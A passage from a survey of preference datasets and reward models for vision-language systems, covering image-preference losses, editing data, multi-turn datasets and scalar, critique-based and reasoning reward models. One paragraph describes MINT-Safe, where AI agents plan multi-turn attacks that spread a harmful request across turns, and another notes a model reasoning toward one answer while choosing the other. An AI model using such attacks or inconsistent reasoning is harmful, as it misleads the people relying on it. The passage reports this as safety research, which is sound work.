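| Generated images and videos | 45.8 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
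| Everything | 60.2 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| Everything except pairs with criteria | 49.8 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Here, training on either text answers or generated images made the model worse at judging the other. Mixing the two kinds of data prevented this but hardly improved on the best specialised model for each task. This is weaker support for joint training than Wang and colleagues found, though the two studies use different starting models and tests. The pairs with criteria raised accuracy on text answers by 10 points but did not improve it on generated images. Training a model to follow users' stated tastes in images may require criteria that people wrote while looking at images.

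### Two ways to write the loss

Reward models for vision-language systems normally compare two texts written for the same input. Image preferences have the opposite form, with one text and two images. *DT2IT-MRM* sets two solutions side by side. Omni-Reward treats each image as the input and the prompt as the answer. Without the optional criterion, its loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen image, prompt) − r(rejected image, prompt))

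DT2IT-MRM instead scores two opposite verdicts, such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse:

loss = −ln σ(r(X, correct verdict) − r(X, wrong verdict))

X contains both images in random order, the prompt and an instruction to compare them.

Omni-Reward's loss compares two scores that share the same text, so the model never learns to prefer one text to another. In DT2IT-MRM's loss, only the text differs and the input stays the same, as when the model judges two answers to a question about a photograph. The order is random, so each verdict is correct about half the time and the model cannot infer the label from the wording alone.

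The researchers compared the two methods by training a model with each on 50,000 choices from HPD v2 and EvalMuse, a similar dataset. Accuracy across three benchmarks was 53.0% with Omni-Reward's method and 63.1% with DT2IT-MRM's. All three benchmarks test judgements of text answers, so the result shows that verdicts make image choices more useful for judging text, but not which method is better for judging images.

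Omni-Reward gives each image its own score, which is more convenient for selecting images than verdicts are. Best-of-N selection needs N scores, and the ranking is always consistent. Verdicts require a series of comparisons, and the model could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

### When the request is to change a picture

When editing an image, the parts of the picture that the user did not mention should also stay the same. If someone asks for a red hat, a new portrait with a red hat may be beautiful and match the instruction but show a different face. Returning the original unchanged preserves everything but ignores the request.

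For *EditHF-1M* (2026), people separately judged visual quality, compliance with the instruction and preservation of the original image. The paper reports more than 29 million preference pairs and 148,000 average ratings. *EditReward* (2025) provides about 200,000 manually annotated preferences on edits made from written instructions. *OneReward* (2025) collected preference pairs for three narrower tasks: filling in part of an image, extending it beyond its borders and removing objects.

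Reward models built for other tasks transfer poorly to image editing. In tests by Jin and colleagues that excluded ties, UnifiedReward picked the better edit 46.9% of the time, PickScore 57.5% and HPS v2 60.9%. PickScore and HPS v2 score one image against one text, so they cannot compare an edit with the original. Omni-Reward's scalar model reached 65.7%, and GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, reached 73.9%.

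### Millions of votes on a live site

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, reports that it trained a reward model for generated images on more than 3 million preference pairs, based on requests from its users. That is over three times as many pairs as Pick-a-Pic had gathered by the time of its paper. The model gives each image a single score. Arena reports that the model beat the next-best model of the same kind by more than 9 points on Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2025), which contains expert judgements of generated images. The models differed in age and design as well as training data, so the preference data may explain only part of the lead.

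Arena also says that users' expectations change and that obvious failures become rarer as generators improve, which is a problem for anyone reusing the 2023 datasets. ImageReward's annotators found distorted or missing body parts in about 21% of images, averaged across types of prompt. Their choices give a reward model many examples of rejecting malformed bodies but fewer of choosing between two competent pictures.

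### The next request

A single choice between images does not record what the person wants changed or which image would have been easier to revise. For example, someone who asks for a birthday card may pick the image with the better cat, then ask for a red hat and more room for the name. The rejected image might have had more room for the name.

Pick-a-Pic's users could edit their prompts at any time, but the app responded with new images instead of changing the one they had chosen. Each example pairs one prompt with two images, so a researcher would have to reconstruct a user's corrections from separate examples. Editing datasets do start from an existing picture, but a judgement of one edit does not show whether the result still suits the user after further changes. Arena finds votes at the end of a longer exchange hard to interpret, because a user may be reacting to an earlier decision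 or an intermediate result as well as to the final image.

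## Multi-turn data: what single answers leave out, and how it is built

Single-turn preference data record which of two answers to a single message is better. Multi-turn data record which answer is better within a conversation, or which of two whole conversations is better. Most preference datasets described so far are single-turn, even where their questions came from conversations. For example, some of the source datasets for MM-RLHF contained multi-turn conversations, which Zhang and colleagues considered "less suitable for response generation" and split into separate questions.

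In a recorded conversation, the user's later messages respond to what one particular system wrote. New models that are given the third message can either continue from two earlier answers they did not write or start again from the first message, in which case the user's recorded replies may no longer fit. For LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues kept the earlier answers and replaced only the last one in each conversation. Splitting conversations into single turns avoids this problem but removes whatever connects one message to the next.

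### A drawing revised over four turns

Suppose a café owner wants to paint a sign. She uploads a pencil sketch of a fox and asks for a clean version. The system mistakes the tail for a scarf and adds a coffee cup. In her second message, she says the scarf is a tail and asks the system to remove the cup. In her third, she asks for something simpler, and in her fourth, she asks which paints to buy.

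If a dataset builder cuts this conversation into four items, the third consists of a picture and a request to make it simpler. An annotator compares two new versions, one with only a plain fox and one that adds a cup, and may well prefer the cup because it suits a café. That label is reasonable for the isolated request, but it is wrong because the owner has already rejected the cup.

Single-turn labels have no way of recording several things that matter to her:

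- The system has to remember which suggestions she rejected.
- "Simpler" could mean fewer colours or fewer lines. Asking her which she means may be better than guessing, but an annotator who sees only that turn may treat the question as a failure to produce a picture.
- Once she has pointed out the tail, the system has to recover from its misreading and stop calling it a scarf.
- The new fox should have the same colours and line width as the last one, which nobody can check from one image.
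- Her request for a simpler design needs a picture, while her question about paint mainly needs a list.
- The task is finished only when she has a design she can paint. Four answers that each look good might not get her there.

### How errors carry over

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle a false assumption during a conversation. The researchers built 4,992 six-turn conversations about real images. The third message always assumes something false, for example by asking why an animal that is not in the picture is running. They tested 11 models on 2,000 of these conversations and used GPT-5 to grade the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

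| Turn | What the user does | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what the image shows | 68 | 65 | 62 |
| 2 | Asks about details and positions | 39 | 37 | 35 |
| 3 | Assumes something false | 47 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | Refers back to it with a word such as "it" | 52 | 59 | 24 |
| 5 | Asks for a conclusion based on it | 49 | 65 | 11 |
| 6 | Asks the model to look closely at the image again | 78 | 76 | 74 |

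The three models are within six points of each other on the first turn, but Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are more than 50 points apart on the fifth. A dataset of only first questions would have shown little sign of that difference.

All three models did best on the last turn, so they could evidently still read the image after getting it wrong. But each turn asks a different kind of question, so the conversation's history is not the only cause of the earlier declines, and the last question may be easier. In practice, a user who does not know that the model has made a mistake has no reason to tell it to look again.

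Per-turn averages can also make a conversation look better than it was. GPT-5 answered about half the questions correctly on each of turns three, four and five, but got all three right in only 23% of conversations.

Users can also spread a harmful request over several turns so that no single message reveals the aim. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on safety preferences for single questions still produced harmful answers in conversations. To build their dataset, MINT-Safe, the researchers had one AI agent plan an attack, a second carry it out over about four turns, and a third answer. The attacking agent can also generate images to support the attack.

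The 11,270 conversations in MINT-Safe have no human preference labels. Several AI judges checked each one, and the researchers kept only those that every judge approved. People reviewed a tenth of the kept conversations and agreed with the judges 86% of the time. Requiring unanimity removes unreliable examples, but it probably also removes borderline cases, where a system most needs guidance.

### People choosing at every turn

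Another approach is to let people steer the conversation while they judge it. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this for HH-RLHF, a text-only dataset from 2022. For the helpfulness part of the dataset, crowdworkers compared two answers at every turn and picked the more helpful one. The conversation then continued from that answer, so if it was confusing, they had to deal with the confusion themselves.

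Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, used a similar procedure for generated images. About 100 paid raters each thought of a picture and described it in at most 12 words. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, proposed expanded versions of the description. The system picked four at random and showed four images for each. The rater chose the best group of four images, and the model took that choice into account in its next proposals. After five rounds, the rater confirmed each choice and judged whether each round had improved on the one before. Preference data rarely includes this last judgement, which records whether the session was making progress.

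The raters completed more than 7,000 sessions with over 500,000 images. The researchers named the dataset PASTA, after the agent they later trained using it. The raters had thought of the pictures themselves, so they knew what they were looking for, but they were inventing tasks for pay. They could also send a short comment with each choice, but most did not. The instructions told them to judge images against their original idea, so a rater who came to prefer an unexpected image was supposed to ignore that change of mind.

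### InterMT's seed questions

PASTA's answers consist only of images. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset of conversations in which both sides can use text and images, and calls it the first of its kind. PASTA had already recorded human choices over several turns, so the claim holds only for conversations whose answers combine text and images.

Chen and colleagues started InterMT with 100,000 examples of text with images. Of these, 72.1% came from public datasets and 22.8% from websites such as WikiHow and Pinterest, and the researchers wrote the other 5.1%. One of the public datasets was MM-RLHF, so some of InterMT's conversations may have started from questions that Zhang and colleagues had taken from older conversations.

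GPT-4o judged which examples were likely to lead to a longer exchange and helped to rewrite them. This left 15,604 seed questions, each of which opens a conversation. They cover more than 15 kinds of task, including image editing, visual stories, product design and data visualisation. The selection rests on five reasons why a conversation might continue:

1. The user senses a gap in their knowledge but cannot say exactly what they need.
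2. The first answer was unsatisfactory, so the user tries again.
3. The task is complex and has to proceed in steps.
4. The user is exploring or wants company, and their interests shift along the way.
5. The user's need involves both words and pictures, and it takes several turns to work out how they fit together.

The first four reasons come from theories of how people search for information, which Chen and colleagues cite from works published between 1982 and 2004. The reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not check them against logs of people using vision-language models. About 42% of the resulting InterMT conversations have five or more turns, whereas the VisionArena conversations with votes, which come from a public site, averaged 1.3. InterMT can therefore be used to study what happens in long conversations, but not how often people have them or why.

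### AI agents on both sides

AI agents wrote the rest of each conversation, with the same pool of models playing user and assistant. The pool included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models. Each round had four steps:

1. Agents playing the user propose ten possible messages. Their instructions tell them to act like a curious and thoughtful person and to choose an intention, such as asking for more detail, challenging the answer, reacting emotionally or ending the conversation. A filter keeps one to three messages that differ from each other.
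2. Agents playing the assistant write at least ten answers to each message. If an answer needs a picture, the agent inserts a short description of it.
3. GPT-4o decides whether to generate the picture, edit an existing one or search the web, and the chosen tool returns several candidates.
4. The pipeline picks an image for each description and keeps two to four answers per message.

The pipeline continues from several answers at once, so each seed question grows into a tree. With M messages per round and N answers to each, every round multiplies the number of paths by M × N. For example, two messages with three answers each give six branches per round, so three rounds give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 paths.

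These 216 paths overlap heavily, so they provide much less variety than 216 conversations that began separately. The tree contains only 258 different answers (6 + 36 + 216), and each first-round answer appears in 36 paths. If one of those first answers misreads the image, the mistake is in the history of all 36.

Chen and colleagues then removed paths with irrelevant images or follow-up questions that strayed too far. They kept 52,600 conversations, about 3.4 for each seed question, with an average of 5.33 images each.

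### How the pipeline picked its images

The choice of images affects what annotators later see. The pipeline scored each candidate by

score = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × match

Quality combines resolution, sharpness, contrast, colour and brightness, each rescaled so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Match is the CLIP similarity between image and description, rescaled from the range −1 to 1.

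This formula can favour a good-looking but irrelevant image. Suppose CLIP gives a relevant image a similarity of 0.3 and an irrelevant one 0.2. After rescaling, their match scores are 0.65 and 0.60, and the difference adds only 0.015 to the relevant image's total. The irrelevant image wins if its quality score is higher by just over 0.02. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash later checked whether images were consistent with earlier turns, which may have caught some of these cases.

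The instructions also called for the assistant to include at least one image where relevant and suggested ending an answer with a question to keep the conversation going. The dataset is therefore weak evidence about when people want a picture or would rather end the conversation.

*IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) took examples of this decision from human writers. The team collected 100,000 sequences of text and images from travel guides, encyclopedia articles, cooking tutorials and children's stories. In most of these, a person had decided where a picture would help. But the writers were addressing general readers, and a language model wrote the matching requests afterwards. The sequences are also not paired with worse versions, so they are examples to imitate rather than preferences.

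### What InterMT's annotators scored

Thirty full-time annotators, paid roughly $8.50 to $10 an hour, judged the InterMT conversations. They first scored individual turns on four criteria and compared turns from two conversations. They then scored and compared the whole conversations on five other criteria. Scores run from 0 to 3, except that style coherence also allows −1. A second team reviewed the labels and sent back those with low consistency, and the researchers checked 20% themselves. This process produced 32,459 sets of labels.

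The table gives the percentage agreement between annotators on each criterion. For three of the criteria, Chen and colleagues also measured agreement when annotators wrote their reasons, criticisms and suggested improvements.

| Level | Criterion | What annotators checked | Agreement | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Image-text consistency | Whether the text fits that turn's images | 82.8 | 87.2 |
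| Turn | Visual quality | Whether images look natural and undistorted | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| Turn | Contextual coherence | Whether the answer follows from earlier turns | 85.9 | – |
| Turn | Text quality | Whether the writing is clear and correct | 86.3 | – |
| Conversation | Context awareness | Whether the system remembers what the user said | 82.1 | – |
| Conversation | Helpfulness and completeness | Whether the user gets everything they asked for | 81.4 | – |
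| Conversation | Crucial steps | Whether the necessary steps come in the right order | 83.7 | 88.3 |
| Conversation | Image-text consistency | Whether text and images fit throughout | 80.6 | – |
| Conversation | Style coherence | Whether the images look as if they belong together | 83.2 | – |

Several of these criteria would help the café owner. The context-awareness guidelines tell annotators to penalise a system that repeats a suggestion the user has rejected. Style coherence covers whether the fox looks consistent from one version to the next, and helpfulness and crucial steps cover whether she ends up with a usable design.

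The criteria cover her other needs less well. None of them rewards asking a useful question. Under contextual coherence, an answer scores 3 only if it is fully consistent with what came before. Read literally, that means a system that keeps calling the tail a scarf would score higher than one that admits its mistake.

The guidelines are also stricter about missing pictures than about unnecessary ones. For style coherence, images that clash completely score 0, while a missing required image scores −1. In one example, an assistant helping a user with a cake design loses points for suggesting frosting without showing a new picture. The penalty is probably right for a cake, but the guidelines have no example of an assistant that should have answered in words alone.

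### Reading the agreement figures

Agreement of 81% to 86% is hard to compare with the 62.5% that Ji and colleagues found in *Align Anything* for questions about images. Chen and colleagues do not explain whether annotators had to give the same score or only prefer the same answer, and the reviewers had returned inconsistent labels for correction.

The annotators may also have often agreed by chance. When the researchers tested AI judges, GPT-4o gave the same text-quality score as the annotators 81% of the time, but its scores correlated only weakly with theirs (0.27). This pattern is likely if most answers received the same score, in which case even careless annotators would often agree. Cohen's kappa would correct for chance agreement.

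The paper states that written feedback raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, but its table shows gains of 4.4, 1.7 and 4.6 points. Explaining a score still seems to make it more consistent, as Ji and colleagues also found.

The nine scores also overlap in the information they carry. The correlation between image-text consistency and visual quality was as high as 0.81. Chen and colleagues suggest that people need to see an image clearly before they can judge whether it fits the text. An attractive image may also make annotators more lenient when they judge how well it fits the text. If so, a reward model trained on the consistency scores would partly learn to reward attractive images.

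### Two kinds of comparison

The tree provides both turn-level and conversation-level preferences. A turn-level preference compares two answers that follow the same conversation, including the user's latest message. A conversation-level preference compares two whole conversations that share only the seed question.

The example tree with 216 paths has 86 user messages after the seed question. Each message has three answers and therefore three possible pairs, which makes 258 turn-level pairs. But the tree has 23,220 possible pairs of whole conversations (216 × 215 / 2), so annotators can compare only a small sample of them.

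Conversation-level labels are also harder to interpret. Suppose the simulated user asks for a darker background in one conversation and a complete redesign in a different style in the other. The first conversation may win because its user asked for something easier. A turn-level comparison avoids this problem because both answers respond to the same message. However, it does not capture the benefit of an answer that looks ordinary now but makes the next request easier to fulfil. Chen and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of label.

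### Human judgements of simulated users

The main limitation of InterMT is that it has no real users, so its human annotators judge conversations they did not need themselves. An annotator can see whether the assistant followed the instructions for a living-room design, but the room does not exist, so nobody can judge the design by living with it.

Judging for someone else is difficult. In Pick-a-Pic, outsiders often failed to guess users' choices. InterMT annotators' guesses can't be checked this way because there are no users whose choices they could be compared with.

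Simulated users probably also behave differently from people. They have no deadline and no stake in the outcome. The listed intentions do not include changing one's mind, although an agent could define its own intentions. Because the same models write the questions and the answers, the questions may favour tasks those models can do.

The annotation rules also remove some of the difficulties that real users cause. Annotators could withdraw a question if it lacked context, contained a factual error or, like creative writing, was too subjective to judge by an objective standard. Yet unclear requests are the first of the five reasons for continuing a conversation, and creative writing is one of the dataset's task types. If annotators applied the rules strictly, they discarded some of the conversations in which a system most needs to ask what the user means or correct a false assumption.

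Anyone planning to use the dataset commercially should check its terms, because the paper mentions two licences and one of them forbids commercial use.

### What newer datasets add

Most multi-turn data released since InterMT are for image editing. *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025) has 72,000 sequences of two to five edits to real photographs, and 56,000 preference pairs, each with one successful and one failed edit. The pairs are separate from the sequences, so the sequences do not show which of two edits would have been a better basis for the next.

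*MT-EditFlow* (2026) builds on that dataset with 2,319 images and three planned edits for each. Multi-turn editing improved as training included more turns, and single edits improved too. *Edit-R2* (2026) deals with instructions that apply for a whole session, such as leaving the background alone. An AI judge supplies part of the reward, and the researchers average four of its scores because this made training steadier.

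*MTEdit* (2026) points out that many tests of multi-turn editing stop after about three turns, which is too early to see errors accumulate. For its training data, a vision-language model plans a sequence of edits, and a commercial image model then draws the sequence on one canvas.

In both *MT-EditFlow* and *MTEdit*, a pipeline plans the edits in advance. A person usually chooses the second edit after seeing the result of the first, often to fix something wrong with it. Planned sequences can teach a system to preserve a face through several changes, but they don't show how people react to its mistakes.

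The table compares the main sources of multi-turn data in this section.

| Dataset | Year | Who plays the user | Size | Turns | Answers contain | Source of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, Nabati and colleagues | 2024 | Paid raters | More than 7,000 sessions | 5 | Images | The same raters |
| InterMT, Chen and colleagues | 2025 | AI agents | 52,600 conversations | 42% have five or more | Text and images | Paid annotators |
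| MINT-Safe, Zhu and colleagues | 2026 | AI agents | 11,270 conversations | 4 on average | Text | AI judges |
| *MM-Snowball*, Jiang and colleagues | 2026 | Planned by a pipeline | 4,992 conversations | 6 | Text | Planted errors |
| *MT-EditFlow* | 2026 | Planned by a pipeline | 2,319 sequences | 3 | Images | Automatic rewards |

Of the datasets in the table, only PASTA has the person who makes the requests also judge the results, and only InterMT has human judgements of answers that mix text and images.

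### Interactions without preference data

The largest gap is data from real users whose aims change. *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (2026) varies the preference from one item to the next, including some unusual ones. But an automated pipeline produced every item, each consisting of an image, a stated preference and one question with four possible answers, so the dataset doesn't show real users changing their minds.

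*ImageGem* (2025) comes closer to real behaviour, with logs of 57,000 people using image generators between September 2023 and January 2025. The logs are grouped by person, so researchers could study how someone's taste develops. But because image generators only return pictures, the logs don't show when a person would have preferred an explanation or a question to another picture.

The HH-RLHF procedure could fill part of this gap if participants brought their own tasks. They would choose between two answers at each turn and say at the end whether they had got what they wanted and whether their aim had changed. A five-turn conversation would give five turn-level preferences and one judgement of the outcome, but no preference between whole conversations, because each participant sees only one. Asking them to repeat the task with another system would not give a fair comparison, because they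 would know better what to ask for the second time.

Video and speech are further gaps, and Chen and colleagues name video and audio as the next step for InterMT. *Align Anything* has preference data for audio and video, and Jin and colleagues included generated videos in their training data, but each item pairs one prompt with two answers. In a spoken conversation, timing also matters. A correct answer can come too late, or the system may keep talking when the user tries to interrupt. Someone filming a repair may ask about "that screw" after the camera has moved on, and a judge who sees only the last frame cannot tell which screw they meant.

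None of the datasets in the table covers actions on a screen, such as filling in a form or changing a setting. InterMT's agents call image tools, but its nine criteria concern the resulting text and pictures, not the choice of tool. When a system acts for a user, the written answer may be the least important part. The user can ask again if the system describes an email badly, but a better answer on the next turn will not undo an email sent to the wrong person.

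## Training a reward model on single answers

Most reward models for vision-language systems are trained on single-turn data. They differ mainly in the text they produce. A scalar reward model produces no text and outputs only a score. A generative reward model produces its verdict as text, usually when given two answers together. A critique-based reward model produces a written assessment of one answer and then a score for that answer.

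A general vision-language model can judge answers without further training, but the results are unstable. On VL-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, picked the better answer 48% of the time. *Learning What Matters* reports 32% for the same model, perhaps because the two teams used different prompts or treated unclear verdicts differently. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a scalar reward model on about 190,000 pairs, it reached 73%.

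### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model has a scoring layer in place of the word-prediction layer and needs only labelled pairs for training. Builders still have to choose a base model, decide which parts of it to train and select the pairs.

Zang and colleagues built IXC-2.5-Reward on their own 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its scoring layer uses the average of all the tokens' features. Wang and colleagues built Skywork-VL Reward on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its scoring layer uses only the features at the end of the answer. Those features can represent the whole input because each token's features depend on everything before it.

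Wang and colleagues froze the image encoder, as Zang and colleagues had, but trained the projector. Freezing the encoder preserves visual skills that the base model learned from far more data than any preference dataset contains. But the reward model then cannot learn to detect details that the encoder discards.

Both teams also included text-only pairs so that the reward model could still judge conversations without images. Wang and colleagues first trained only on pairs with images. They then added the text pairs, which made up about 30% of the total, and continued at a tenth of the learning rate. Roughly 50,000 of their comparisons came from in-house annotators, who judged long solutions to math and science problems.

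Zang and colleagues removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. To test this filter, they also trained a chat model using a reward model trained on the unfiltered pairs. Without the filter, the chat model's answers averaged 361 tokens instead of 274, and its score on WildVision's benchmark was 76.2 instead of 74.6. The researchers kept the filter because they concluded that the benchmark's AI judge gave higher scores to long answers, including ones with detail that users would not want.

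### Testing the choices one at a time

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports ablations, which change one part of a system and keep the rest the same. The default setup was Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on about 200,000 preference pairs from sources including MM-RLHF, VLFeedback and RLHF-V.

The first experiments were on the scorer. The table shows its accuracy on two benchmarks with one to five layers. The strict measure counts a question as correct only if the model ranks every pair of answers to that question correctly. Tanh and SiLU are nonlinear functions used between layers to let the scorer learn more than a weighted sum of its inputs.

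| Layers | Function between layers | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 71.2 | 87.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | None | 71.7 | 90.0 | 71.7 |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 | 76.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 | 80.4 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 | 73.9 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 | 73.9 |

Two layers with SiLU did best, and the team adopted that design. The size of its advantage is uncertain. Two layers without an activation function between them can only compute what one layer can, yet the results of these two designs differ by up to 2.9 points. Five layers also beat four by 4.4 points on VL-RewardBench, even though four did worse than three. Variation between training runs could explain a good part of these differences.

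Two common additions to the loss did not help. One penalises pairs whose scores are far from zero:

penalty = λ × (chosen score + rejected score)²

The team tested two additions to the Bradley-Terry loss. The first, weighted by λ, was meant to anchor the scale of the scores, which the plain loss lets shift from prompt to prompt. Accuracy generally fell as λ rose from 0 to 0.1. The second divided each score by the logarithm of the answer's length, to stop long answers from winning on length alone. It brought no improvement either, so the team kept the plain loss.

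### What text-only pairs can teach

The same researchers trained a separate scalar model on each of more than ten datasets. The results for four of them show the benefits and limits of training on pairs without images. RewardBench, in the last column, tests only judgements of text.

| Training data | Contains images | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
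| RLAIF-V | Yes | 92.4 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| MMPR v1.2 | Yes | 95.5 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| Tulu-3 | No | 60.4 | 70.1 | 79.9 |
| Olmo-2 | No | 57.6 | 71.4 | 81.6 |

On Multimodal RewardBench, a broad test, the models trained without images did slightly better than those trained with them. Much of the benchmark covers knowledge, mathematics and safety, which models can learn from text. But the text-only models were not far above chance at spotting hallucinations, the task that most requires checking an answer against the picture. RLAIF-V's score on hallucinations may be somewhat inflated because some of its training data overlaps with the test.

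Text pairs helped with image tasks, but a model trained on seven datasets, three of them with images, judged text no better than one trained on only the four text datasets. Language models of about the same size, trained on the same text, judged text better than both. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate reward model for requests without images.

The choice of base model mattered about as much as its size. On VL-RewardBench, Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.1% with 3 billion parameters, 79.8% with 7 billion and 82.8% with 32 billion. InternVL3, another open model family, scored 74.8% with 8 billion. But on RewardBench, the same InternVL3 model scored 84.0% and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.8%.

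The finished BaseReward combines the two-layer scorer with all seven datasets, which contain 2.8 million pairs, about 70% of them from MMPR. The team trained it on 64 Nvidia H100 processors. It used 14 times as many pairs as the default setup, and accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 76.5% to 82.2%. Accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench fell from 92.9% to 91.8%, a difference of two pairs out of 170. That benchmark uses questions from the MM-RLHF dataset, which the smaller training set already covered, so adding data from other sources could help little.

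Averaging the scores of two reward models built on different base models further raised the result on VL-RewardBench, from 79.9% for each model alone to 83.4%. On Multimodal RewardBench, the average did slightly worse than the better of the two models. Weighting the models by their accuracy on held-out pairs was no better than a simple average.

### Writing a critique before scoring

A scalar reward model makes no use of the reasons that annotators write down. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues kept the word-prediction layer of their base model, LLaVA-OV-7B, and added a scoring layer beside it. The model writes a critique of an answer, and the scoring layer then reads the image, question, answer and critique. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

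critique loss = −Σ ln P(next token of the reference critique)

score loss = ln(1 + exp(r(rejected answer, its critique) − r(chosen answer, its critique)))

The critique loss trains the model to predict each token of the critique from the image, the question, the answer and the critique so far. The score loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a critique added to each input. During training, the scoring layer receives reference critiques, because the model's own early critiques would be too unreliable to learn from. No reference exists when the model is in use, so the scoring layer receives the critique the model generates.

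Training directly on the annotators' brief reasons helped little, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them, with instructions not to add speculation. The next table gives the results on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The category results imply that the strict measure covers only 46 questions, and the last column shows how many of them each version ranked correctly.

| Version | Accuracy on pairs | Strict measure, as published | Questions ranked correctly |
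|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring alone | 75% | 50% | 26 |
| Trained on human reasons | 79% | 57% | 26 |
| Trained on expanded reasons | 85% | 67% | 31 |
| Given human reasons at test time | 93% | 87% | 40 |

The published 50% for scoring alone does not match the category results, which add up to 26 of 46 questions, or 57%. If the category results are right, training on the short human reasons made no difference on the strict measure. With expanded reasons, the model got five more questions right, which is encouraging but may be partly due to chance because the test is so small.

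In the last row, the annotators' reasons replace the model's own critiques, and the model gets nine more questions right. The scoring layer can evidently turn a good critique into a correct ranking, so most of the remaining mistakes arise earlier, when the model fails to notice or describe what is wrong with an answer. The critiques are therefore the first thing to work on when improving such a system.

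However, 87% is not a realistic target, because the people who wrote the reasons had also ranked the answers, and their comments may reveal the ranking. In the safety category, the model ranked the answers correctly for only one question in six, with or without the human reasons.

Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores did not help. The researchers found that performance fell, because an occasional inaccurate critique distorted the average.

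Later results are less favourable to critique-based reward models. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained one on GPT-4o's critiques and compared it with a scalar model that used the same preference pairs and base model. The scalar model scored 75.6% on VL-RewardBench, and the critique-based model scored 62.8%. They attribute the weak result to the quality of the critiques, and human-written ones might have worked better. But even their simplest scalar model, with a single scoring layer, reached 71% on the strict measure, above the original critique-based model's 67%. That scalar model had a newer base model and different training data, which may matter more than whether a reward model writes critiques.

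### Learning to write a verdict

Training a model to imitate written judgements requires someone to write them. Reinforcement learning needs only the label. The model reads a question with two answers, reasons about them and names a winner, and it earns a reward if the winner matches the label. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a reward model this way in four steps:

1. **Imitate.** GPT-4o wrote reasoning for about 200,000 preference pairs, and the model learned to reproduce it. This taught it the format and gave it a starting point.
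2. **Select hard pairs.** The researchers counted GPT-4o's attempts at each pair. They kept those on which it needed at least two attempts to match the label, or failed three times.
3. **Reinforce correct verdicts.** The model judged these harder pairs and earned a reward when it agreed with the label.
4. **Check the reasoning.** Another vision-language model checked whether the reasoning supported the verdict, and consistent judgements earned an extra reward.

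The second step may collect wrong labels along with hard questions. If an annotator chose the wrong answer, a competent judge will disagree with the label on every attempt. The cleaning stage of *DT2IT-MRM* treats such disagreement as a sign that the label may be wrong, whereas R1-Reward's training concentrates on the examples that produce it.

The fourth step addresses the model's tendency during training to argue for one answer and then choose the other, which it did often. Rewarding only correct verdicts does not prevent this, because a correct verdict earns the same reward even when it contradicts the reasoning before it.

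Training was also unstable at first. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its batch:

adjusted reward = (reward − batch average) / batch standard deviation

Suppose a batch has 255 correct judgements, which each earn 1, and one wrong judgement, which earns 0. The wrong one gets an adjusted reward of about −16, so it can dominate the update. The researchers set any adjusted reward beyond ±3 to zero. They also limited how strongly a change in a token's probability could affect the loss. Training collapsed around step 150 with the standard algorithm, Reinforce++, but remained stable with these changes, and the model's judgements became about 15% shorter than the base model's.

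If rewards are 1 or 0, a wrong verdict falls outside the ±3 limit whenever less than 10% of the batch is wrong, so a model that gets 95% of its training pairs right would learn nothing from its remaining mistakes. Choosing hard pairs makes this less likely.

### Comparing the designs on the same data

In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues compared all three designs with the same preference data. The coding and safety columns are categories within Multimodal RewardBench.

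| Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6 | 64.5 | 49.3 | 42.9 |
| Critique, then score | 62.8 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 78.5 |
| Verdict only, untrained | 53.1 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 77.6 |
| Verdict only, trained | 73.1 | 69.3 | 55.5 | 75.3 |
| Reasoning and verdict, imitation only | 64.1 | 72.5 | 57.4 | 95.7 |
| Reasoning and verdict, with reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 71.4 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 99.6 |

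The scalar model scored highest on VL-RewardBench. R1-Reward scored highest on Multimodal RewardBench, where its largest leads were in coding and safety. The researchers suggest that a generative model can use knowledge of these subjects from its base model, and that a scalar model could catch up with suitable training data. Their results support the point about training data for safety, where a scalar model trained on Tulu-3's text pairs scored 94.7%. In coding, no scalar model trained on the datasets they examined in detail scored above 58%.

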